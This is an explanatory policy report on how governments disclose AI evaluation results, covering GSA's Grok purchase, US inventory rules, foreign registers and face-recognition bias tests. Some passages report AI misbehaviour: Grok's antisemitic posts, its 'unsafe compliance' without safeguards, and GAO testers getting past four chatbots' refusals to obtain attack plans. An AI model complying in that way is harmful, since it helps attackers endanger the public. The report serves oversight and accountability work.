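# What governments should disclose about the results of evaluations of AI systems they buy

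## Why governments test the AI they buy, and who wants the results

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) from outside vendors for many kinds of work, from chatbots that help officials draft documents to software that helps decide who receives a benefit. Use is growing quickly. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

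Agencies test many AI systems before buying them, and some afterwards. An evaluation is any structured test or review of an AI system by or for the government, such as a benchmark run (a fixed set of questions with scored answers) or a field trial. It covers the purchased AI system, meaning the vendor's model, product or service together with the settings and surroundings in which the agency uses it. The settings matter because the same model can behave well or badly depending on its instructions, and a vendor's own scores may not cover the agency's setup.

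Most results stay inside the agency. A government has to decide how much of them to publish, how much to share with other agencies, and what to withhold and for how long.

### The purchase of Grok

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X. A line telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims had apparently been added shortly before to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, was looking at Grok at the time. That August, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained the agency's testing method in *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*, an article in FedScoop, a trade publication on federal technology. GSA's testers run a model with no system prompt,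 then with an ordinary one, then with a "negative" one, which presumably pushes the model toward bad behavior. A safety board then considers the whole model family. Whitman also wanted to know how well the models matched what vendors had advertised to agencies.

On September 25, 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could get Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 until March 2027. The announcement covered the price, the length of the offer and the engineers xAI would lend to agencies, but included no test results. An unnamed GSA official described the results to FedScoop for *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The safety team had analyzed Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the July failures and looked for systemic bias. Using those results, the office of GSA's chief data officer decided that Grok 4 was usable within the team's guidelines.

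On February 27, 2026, The Wall Street Journal published a less favorable account, *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*. It quoted an unpublished GSA report, according to which Grok's safety failures went beyond edge cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Unsafe compliance means doing what a user asks when the model should refuse. People familiar with the matter also told the newspaper that the National Security Agency (NSA) carried out a classified review of several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in other models, including Anthropic's Claude.

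Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, replied on the record that GSA rigorously evaluates frontier models, had followed its established procedures here and maintained its "determination to keep it on schedule". In federal purchasing, a schedule is a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can order from, so he most likely meant that Grok would stay available.

Some of these claims are better sourced than others. GSA's press release, Whitman's interview and Gruenbaum's statement are on the record. They show that GSA tested Grok, roughly how it did so, and that it kept the product on offer. The sentence quoted from the GSA report comes from a document the public cannot read. Everything known about the NSA review comes from unnamed people, as does the claim that Grok is more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which manipulated data corrupts what a model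 learns from. Wilkins, in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, summarized the newspaper's report and relayed that the warnings reached GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, also citing anonymous insiders. The favorable finding that Grok 4 met GSA's guidelines likewise depends on one unnamed official.

The approval and the critical sentence may both be accurate. "Unguarded configurations" probably means runs without a protective system prompt or filter, which would fit the first of Whitman's test conditions. A model can fail there and still pass with safeguards in place. The quoted sentence includes no version number, date or failure rate, so the two findings may also concern different versions. The NSA review predates Grok 4. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct, though an agency considering ordering Grok would need to know.

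Advocacy groups and senators have asked for more information. In October 2025, organizations led by the nonprofit Public Citizen called on GSA to publish its determination "at the very least", according to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*. On February 9, 2026, before the newspaper story, six senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's network. They asked whether the department had reviewed Grok's earlier incidents and compared it comprehensively with other chatbots (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). After the story, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Hegseth a letter on March 15 asking for a summary of the GSA and NSA concerns, an explanation of what the department had done about each, and whether it had run any test and evaluation process on Grok (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

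In July 2026 Public Citizen filed Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests with GSA and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). FOIA gives anyone a right to agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Public Citizen's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) to OMB said that, to the group's knowledge, OMB had released no final compliance determination or completed review of Grok.

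Grok went live on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, on August 31, 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, the department's press releases indicated that the product had cleared Impact Level 5, an authorization for storing and processing sensitive unclassified data. This authorization concerns the security of the hosting environment, not whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests or gives correct answers.

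### Kinds of evaluation, in the order of a purchase

An agency may run a pre-award comparison, in which it gives competing systems the same tasks and compares their scores before it awards a contract. The six senators were asking about this kind of comparison, and the NSA's reported review of several models was probably similar. The comparison produces a set of test questions, a table of scores for each product and a memo explaining the choice. The file is awkward to release whole because it contains the losing bidders' scores as well as the winner's.

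After the vendor delivers, the agency runs an acceptance test to check the system against the requirements in the contract. The record is usually a checklist of passes and failures, a list of defects for the vendor to repair and a signed decision. GSA's approval of Grok resembles an acceptance test in form, but GSA approved a model family for a catalog. An agency that later orders the model and connects it to its own files and instructions is using a different system, and it cannot learn from GSA's approval how that system behaves.

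Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. It can take place before or after a government awards a contract. The record contains the prompts the testers tried, the model's answers, a count of successful attempts and, for each success, the steps that led to it.

A GAO test from spring 2026 shows why such a record needs careful reading. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) described how GAO staff, without telling the developers, asked four commercially available chatbots for help with attacks. Two of the four tests concerned a bomb and two concerned economic damage. All four chatbots refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the testers got around the safeguards of all four. One company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO and said that a third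 of the responses were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered toward something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh answered that the testers still got the information they wanted. Both descriptions can be true of the same test, because a refusal rate measures how often the safeguards worked and a red team tests whether anyone can get past them.

In an operational test, typical users work with the system under realistic conditions. A benefits office might let thirty caseworkers use a new tool on live files for two months, then compare their speed and error rates with those of colleagues working without it. The record includes error rates for different groups of applicants, usage logs and the caseworkers' comments, and it often contains personal data. This is the most informative kind of evaluation for the people whose cases the tool affects, but it is slow and costly. GSA officials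 have mentioned red-teaming and safety benchmarks for Grok, neither of which measures how well federal staff do their work with it.

Monitoring continues for as long as the agency uses the system. It produces a series of scores, an incident log and a file of complaints. The unnamed GSA official told FedScoop in September 2025 that the agency was "continuously monitoring" Grok. The July 2025 episode shows why monitoring is needed, because a few words in a system prompt apparently changed the chatbot's behavior while the underlying model stayed the same. All four companies in GAO's test also said their products had improved by the time GAO published, so anyone reading a test result needs to know its date and which version of the product was tested.

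### Who wants the results

People whose cases an AI system affects have the most direct interest in the test results. Someone who lost a benefit after a program flagged their file would want its error rate, especially for people in similar circumstances, to contest the decision. They would not need the prompts a red team used to break the program.

The wider public, including journalists and advocacy groups, mostly wants to judge the agency. Public Citizen says it wants to find out whether the government followed its own standards on AI governance, security, privacy, civil rights and procurement before it approved Grok. Publishing the dated decision and the reasons for it would help considerably with that.

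Legislators and auditors ask for more information and can handle more of it. Two House Democrats wrote to GSA about Grok in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*. Warren's letter requested the communications between the Pentagon, GSA and the NSA, along with the Pentagon's agreement with xAI. She asked for unclassified answers "to the maximum extent practicable", so some answers could be classified.

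Other agencies would use test results to decide whether to buy a system, what safeguards to add and which tests they don't need to repeat. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the NSA's conclusions deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. If so, a classified review changed purchasing decisions in the offices that knew about it, but it couldn't help civilian agencies that didn't know about it. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reported that GSA now plans to handle testing for agencies through USAi, its shared AI platform.

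The vendor wants the result so that it can fix the fault and sometimes dispute the finding. GAO printed statements from all four developers, and Anthropic objected to how GAO had compared the models. A vendor with the exact test questions could tune its product to pass next time without making it safer. Competitors would use a rival's bad score in their sales material, or look in the details for clues to how the rival built its product. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each, so the commercial stakes are considerable.

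Attackers read the same publications as everyone else. A general statement that a chatbot is weak helps them a little by telling them where to try, but a prompt that exploits the weakness helps them more because they don't have to find one themselves.

### Levels of detail

The parts of an evaluation report differ widely in sensitivity, so an agency can release some and withhold others. The least it can disclose is that a test took place. Next is the method, which covers who tested which version, on what kinds of tasks and under what conditions. The headline result is the overall finding, such as a pass, a score or a sentence of judgment. Results by group or condition break that finding down, for instance by the age of applicants or by whether safeguards were on. Raw data are the individual questions, answers and scores. The steps that reproduce a failure are the exact prompts and settings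 that caused it.

The table compares what the public has learned about GSA's evaluations of Grok with what GAO released about its covert test.

| Level of detail | GSA's evaluations of Grok | GAO's test of four chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Confirmed on the record | Published |
| Method | In outline, from a press interview | In outline, with the two attack scenarios and an expert check of the answers |
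| Headline result | A pass, according to an unnamed official | Published: all four gave information usable in an attack |
| Results by group or condition | One leaked sentence on "unguarded configurations" | Summaries of each test, without the models' names |
| Raw data | Unpublished | Withheld, apart from the summaries |
| Steps that reproduce a failure | Unpublished | Withheld for safety |

GAO's subject was at least as dangerous as GSA's, but GAO still published a headline result and a summary of each test. It removed the chatbots' names, so an agency about to buy one of the four cannot tell which suggested a specific hotel as a target and which proposed substations. But GAO ran only one test on each model, so naming them would have encouraged readers to rank them on too small a sample.

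Disclosing GSA's leaked sentence carries much less risk than disclosing GAO's test file. The sentence contains no prompt, and anyone who followed the news in July 2025 already knew that Grok could misbehave. But for an agency about to build a tool on Grok, it is close to the most useful thing in the report, because it is a warning to put safeguards around the model before staff or the public use it. Before placing an order, that agency would want the failure rates with and without safeguards. xAI needed the prompts as soon as the testers had them. The senators could have read the whole report in confidence. The public could have had the main result and the test conditions, which would also have been fairer to xAI than a single sentence without a version number.

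When results are disclosed matters as much as who receives them. Agencies could order Grok from September 25, 2025, but the sentence about unguarded configurations became public five months later, through a newspaper. Buyers needed the finding on the first day if GSA had it before the deal, or in an update if it came after they had ordered. A press release about the price gave them no reason to expect an update.

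## What agencies must publish about AI testing today

US federal agencies must test AI they use for important decisions, and most must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The list shows whether an agency tested a high-impact system but has no field for the result.

### The duty to test

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025) gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. This memo from the director of OMB, usually called M-25-21, replaced one from the Biden administration. A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing.

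AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety, even if a person makes the final decision. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, determining eligibility for benefits and identifying criminal suspects.

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
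- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review
- monitor the system once it is in use
- train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

Agencies that buy AI often can't inspect the vendor's code, model or data. When they can't, they must test the system in other ways, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. The second method is weaker because the vendor sees the test data and runs the test.

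The impact assessment is the fullest record the memo requires. It covers the system's purpose, its expected benefits, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs and the independent reviewer's comments. An official must sign it to accept the risk. Agencies must document that they have applied the safeguards and be ready to report this to OMB, but they don't have to publish the assessment. An outsider who wants to read one has to request it under FOIA.

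An agency can avoid some or all of the safeguards in several ways. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. An agency can also determine that a use presumed to be high-impact does not meet the definition. Finally, the chief AI officer can grant a written waiver exempting a high-impact use from a required safeguard, but must first find that the safeguard would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

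Agencies must publish a summary of each determination and waiver, with the reasons, or state that they have none. An agency therefore has to explain itself publicly if it waives testing, but not if it tests a system and gets a poor result.

The Biden-era memo required agencies to notify the public about their AI systems in plain language. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) points out that M-25-21 replaced that duty with looser wording about consulting the public.

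### The inventory, field by field

The annual list is called the AI use case inventory. A use case is a particular use of AI, such as sorting incoming tips, rather than a product. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set the fields for the latest edition, which agencies had to post on their websites by January 28, 2026. The table shows the fields from which a reader could learn something about testing.

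| Field | Form of answer | What a reader learns about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem to solve, expected benefits, outputs | Free text | What a good test would measure |
| Whether the agency bought the system, and from whom | Multiple choice and a name | Whose product it is, but not which version |
| Data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the model | Free text | Possibly what test data someone used |
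| Has pre-deployment testing been conducted?* | Multiple choice | The status of testing |
| Has an impact assessment been completed?* | Multiple choice | The status of the assessment, but not its content |
| Potential impacts, and how the agency identified them* | Free text | Which harms the agency expects |
| Has an independent review been conducted?* | Multiple choice | The status of the review, but not the reviewer's comments |
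| Is there a process for ongoing monitoring?* | Multiple choice | Whether a process exists, but no scores or incidents |

Agencies have to fill in the fields marked with an asterisk only for high-impact systems that are fully deployed, so the public isn't guaranteed any information about testing until a system is already handling people's cases. Four more of these fields cover staff training, fail-safes, appeals and public feedback, and none of them requires a test score either.

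An agency could volunteer an error rate in one of the free-text fields, but nothing in the guidance prompts it to. The inventory provides only the lowest level of detail described in the previous section, which is that a test took place.

The inventory covers much of the government's AI in even less detail. Agencies may report 20 common uses of commercial AI as a group, unless a use is high-impact. The 20 include drafting documents, summarizing long reports, writing code and searching for agency information, which make up most of what office staff do with a chatbot. The inventory also has no obvious place for tests of a product, like GSA's evaluation of Grok, that aren't tied to a particular use.

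The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to compile an inventory. M-25-21 also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, whichever agency runs it, and most basic and applied research. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the safeguards, but the Defense Department must apply them to AI outside national security systems and publish summaries of its waivers. Without an inventory to compare them with, an outsider can't tell whether the summaries are complete.

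Agencies may remove an entry from the public version if releasing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, for example because a FOIA exemption covers it. If only some details are sensitive, agencies must publish the rest. OMB prohibits withholding information for certain purposes, including to conceal inefficiency or violations of law, or "to prevent embarrassment to an organization or agency". The Justice Department described a similar approach in its *AI Inventory* (2025), where it applied the FOIA standard to sensitive law enforcement uses and favored partial release.

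The embarrassment rule is good, but it does little to get test results published, because it limits what an agency may remove from the inventory, which never included test results.

### One entry for a purchased system

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses a commercial tool to search social media for information about travelers. A third-party website that republishes DHS's data lists the tool as high-impact and deployed, under the entry *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*.

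A citizen can learn from the disclosure that CBP bought the tool from a vendor listed as NexisXplore and began using it on January 1, 2025. The tool detects and translates text, recognizes objects and images, and presents possible matches for an analyst to check. It can also find phone numbers and email addresses that CBP did not have. As a safeguard, CBP says, an officer reviews the results and never relies on them alone.

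The entry lists the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review as "In-progress". The tool had been in use for about a year when DHS posted its inventory in January 2026, so testing that should have come before deployment was still unfinished. This is the most useful fact in the entry, but readers have to compare two fields to find it.

The entry gives no error rate, no date by which testing will finish and no indication of who is doing it. A traveler who posts in Arabic or Tagalog cannot find out how well the tool translates either language. According to the entry, the training data covered many languages and ways of speaking "so as not to cause bias toward a specific demographic". That describes the developers' intent, and only a test could show whether they succeeded. The only harm CBP lists is that the AI could mislabel an object, but a mistranslated joke or a match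 to the wrong person's account seems at least as serious.

The website's copy probably dates from January. DHS filled in most of its risk-management fields in July 2026, so CBP may have changed its answer about testing since then. Even a completed answer would not include the test's result.

Some systems involve more than one agency, which makes it harder to find out who tested what. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of DHS, uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. ICE's entry, *Mobile Fortify*, lists the app as operational since May 20, 2025, and gives some version of "in progress" for every question about safeguards. ICE states that it did not train, test or evaluate the underlying models, which belong to CBP, and refers readers to CBP's entry.

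But ICE's agents use the app on the street, where lighting and camera angles may be poor, and a test of the models alone would not show how often the app picks the wrong person there. The entry did have some value, since Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* called DHS's disclosure the first official confirmation that the app relies on technology from NEC, a Japanese company.

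### How many agencies report testing

OMB's combined file for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which agencies labeled high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of those, and GovExec (2026) cited summarizing clinical data and a call-center voicebot as examples.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally of OMB's file, shows pre-deployment testing as established for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses and in progress for 82. The other 318 have no answer on testing. Only 16 of the 445 have an established appeal process.

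Some of those blanks are allowed, because the 445 include pilots and systems still in development, for which agencies don't have to answer. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure is a better measure of compliance with the reporting rule but still a poor measure of testing, since an agency may have run a test and left the field empty, or ticked the box after a very weak test.

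The numbers also change as agencies revise their entries. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that VA had filled in all nine risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. That is twice the number of uses with established testing that AI Analytics counted across the whole government. Either OMB's combined file lacks VA's update, or VA reported something other than established testing for at least half of its uses.

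Other agencies did less. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. GSA's inventory did not sort uses by risk. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no updates when FedScoop checked.

This is partly an old problem. An earlier GAO review found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. But some information has also disappeared. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said that VA's 2024 inventory described the agency's risk management in more detail than the 2025 release in OMB's file.

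### Waivers and changes of label

Waivers appear to be rare, judging from public documents. FedScoop named one, at the Department of Energy, which covers the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department does not class the tool as high-impact. Langevin listed existing waivers at DHS and GSA as undisclosed. The Department of Labor expected to have none.

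The low number of waivers doesn't show that agencies are meeting the requirements. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary, and the chief AI officer must renew it every year. Reclassifying a system from high-impact to not high-impact is easier. Around the April deadline, the Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. Some of these changes may well be correct, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

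Whether the public hears about testing depends on whether an agency labels an AI use high-impact. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) notes that high-impact status triggers requirements such as pre-deployment testing and human oversight. Across the government, agencies classified 110 uses as AI that they had presumed to be high-impact but then determined was not.

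DHS had 46 of these in January 2026, compared with 51 that it accepted as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One was a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts information from records such as rap sheets and warrants to help ICE officers find people. DHS reasoned that the tool only outputs addresses in a standard format, and that these are not a principal basis for any decision. But officers may go to an address the tool outputs, so its accuracy matters to the people who live there.

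M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification for determinations as well as waivers. OMB's guidance for 2025 gives a deadline and instructions for waiver summaries but has no matching instructions for determinations. This gap may partly explain what happened when DHS revised its inventory in July 2026.

According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), CBP downgraded an identity-checking tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased the risk-management answers it had published. ICE moved a license plate reader from deployed back to pilot and deleted that tool's answers, all of which had read "in-progress". Another ICE entry showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

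Someone who read only the July version would not know that CBP had ever answered the questions about the traveler tool. Keeping old answers visible, with the date and reason for each change, would take agencies almost no work.

### The United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Canada and the European Union

The UK government publishes records of the algorithmic tools its organizations use in decisions that affect the public. Its guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), sets out what each record should contain. According to the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, a December 2024 policy specifies which organizations and tools require a record, and the standard is only a recommendation for the rest of the public sector.

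Unlike the US inventory, a British record has a field for model performance. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022) announced the field as an opportunity for teams to set out the performance metrics they use. The standard gives teams a place to report results but does not clearly require them to do so. A team could write that it measures accuracy and the proportion of false alarms without giving either figure.

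Compliance has been a bigger problem. *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, an article from the Australian research center ADM+S, refers to press reports from late 2024 that many UK departments had failed to list their tools. It found some improvement since then, but many high-risk systems that civil society groups had identified were still missing.

The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced a template better suited to off-the-shelf tools and large language models. The team also planned to publish the remaining records and assess whether existing ones achieve their purpose.

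The Dutch government opened its national algorithm register in December 2022, but no law required public bodies to add entries. The standard form covers an algorithm's purpose, the role of human staff, risk management and any impact assessments. It doesn't require test results. An organization can list its assessments without disclosing their findings, much as a US agency can.

Canada requires more under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the outcome before the system goes live. The answers determine which of four impact levels the system receives. Many of the questions are about process, such as whether the department has a documented procedure for testing data for bias, so the published answers can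 resemble the US inventory.

At every level except the lowest, the department must also have qualified experts review the system, and it must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch. It does not have to publish the scores from its own bias tests, but it must report publicly on how effectively the system meets the program's objectives, which could reveal problems that the review before launch missed. A chatbot that staff use only for drafting falls outside the directive if it plays no part in decisions about people's cases.

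The European Union's AI Act sets up an EU-wide database of high-risk systems. Vendors will register their products, and public authorities will register their use of them and add a summary of their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. For most high-risk systems, the vendor must also upload the instructions for use, which must state the level of accuracy for which the vendor tested and validated the system. If vendors comply, the public will be able to read performance figures, but these will come from the vendor and may not reflect the settings in which an agency uses the product.

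Agencies and vendors don't have this obligation yet, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Once they do, entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a part of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Vendors won't have to upload instructions for use for those systems. The public would therefore see less about a European counterpart of Mobile Fortify than it can now see about the American app, even though the American entry contains no test results.

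## What happened when test results were published, leaked or withheld

Governments publish few test results for the AI they buy, so only a handful of cases show what disclosure changes. Most concern face recognition. Some involve products that the testing agency did not buy, or a model that a city built for itself, but officials faced the same choice about what to release.

### Naming the developers of face recognition

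In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify people in photos as male or female. They used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The paper named the companies and reported that their programs were nearly always right about lighter-skinned men but misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

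Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. They published the comparison in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
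| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and all three had improved most on the group they had served worst. This study comes closer than any other to an experiment on naming vendors. But the first audit had not measured Amazon and Kairos, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The first audit also attracted heavy press coverage, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of naming a company from the effect of bad publicity.

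The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names developers on a much larger scale. It runs two series of tests on face recognition programs that developers choose to submit. The programs decide whether two photos show the same person in one series and search a database for a face in the other. NIST keeps the test photos from developers so that they cannot tune their programs to the test. It publishes each program's error rates under the developer's name and updates the results as new programs arrive.

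In December 2019 NIST published a study of how 189 facial recognition algorithms performed across demographic groups. Many of the algorithms that compared two photos falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits the *Gender Shades* audit with prompting NIST's work on these differences.

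Later results are mixed. The false match rate of Cognitec, a German developer, was highest among West African women aged 65 and over, but it fell in that group from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and 2024. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps between vendors were narrowing. A month later, in September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) described new leaders but lasting differences between groups. According to *Facial recognition technology* (CaraComp, 2026), a vendor's article that cites the Federation of American Scientists, false matches with the best system in March 2025 were still 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. A ratio can be that large when both rates are tiny, so it doesn't show how often errors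 occur in either group.

Developers probably compete for a good place in NIST's tables. Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American company, climbed quickly in both series in 2026, and a public ranking is a cheap way for a newcomer to get noticed. But face recognition improved rapidly over these years for other reasons, and NIST names every developer it tests, so there is no unnamed group for comparison.

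Buyers have used the results too. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's tests that their software's algorithm performed well, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). They had the software tested again for the ways police would use it. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had access to the same public tables, but the national police database kept running Cognitec software from 2020 while the company released several upgrades.

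### The UK police database

Police forces across the UK search about 19 million custody photos to identify faces from CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it published on December 4, 2025. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the program used for these searches, version 5.5 of Cognitec's product.

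The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used photos of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photos, balanced by sex and ethnicity. The database contained another photo of the same person in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

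The program gives each candidate a similarity score, and the police choose the lowest score that counts as a possible match. A higher minimum produces fewer false matches but misses more of the right people.

| Minimum score | Right person found | False match, all volunteers | False match, white women | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
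| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

The "right person found" column covers searches for people who were in the database, and the other columns cover searches for people who weren't. A false match harms the person whose custody photo comes up, because they may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search image.

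These rates don't transfer directly to police work. NPL's photos were generally good, but CCTV images often aren't, and the database police search is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test. The figures for Black women come from only 60 volunteers. NPL also tested the program alone, without the officers who are supposed to check each match.

The Home Office published NPL's whole report, but its own summary was much less informative. The summary said that the program found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. It gave no false match rate, and said only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the program was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. NPL's report gives the false match rates but doesn't identify which setting police use.

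Readers can narrow down the setting by comparing the two documents. In NPL's table, the success rate reaches 99% only at a minimum score of 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, about one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody else, and the rate was far higher at lower settings. The Home Office left readers to work out this error rate, which is the main result for anyone who wants to know how the system treats people.

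The setting also affects how large the bias appears. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false matches were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for white women at certain settings. That is correct at a setting of 0.80. At 0.70 the ratio drops to about five, but the gap between the two groups widens from 10 percentage points to 57. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell the reporters which setting was in use.

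### What the leaked documents added

Wilding and Boffey had also seen internal police documents, which showed that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, about 15 months before the public did. The chiefs' council raised the minimum score, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher score also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

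Neither the report nor the summary included this fact, which is the most important in the case. The published documents describe a technical fault that the authorities were fixing, but the leaked ones show that the police tried a partial remedy and dropped it because it gave them fewer leads. That choice may be defensible, since a stricter setting also misses real offenders, but no outsider could assess it while it was secret.

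A minister's written answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025), gives the rest of the timeline. Ministers heard about the bias in October 2024. NPL delivered its final report in April 2025 and in October updated it for publication. The Home Office released it in December.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for urgent clarity. The ICO was still in dialogue with the Home Office about the bias in March 2026, according to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The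 APCC, the association of elected police commissioners, concluded that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

The Home Office said in its summary that it had acted on the findings by buying a replacement algorithm, which NPL had tested, finding settings with no significant difference between groups. It also said that the police had reissued their training and guidance. The purchase came before publication, so either the private test result prompted it or the department was already planning an upgrade. Publication did not bring the new algorithm into use quickly. In late March 2026 another minister said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), that the police would try it out "in the coming months".

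The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches, and announced this on the day it published the test. That inspection is more likely than the new algorithm to have resulted from publication. It also tested the Home Office's main reassurance, that trained staff check every match and never treat one as evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Guardian, says the inspectors found investigators who did not know this rule, and a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. The algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

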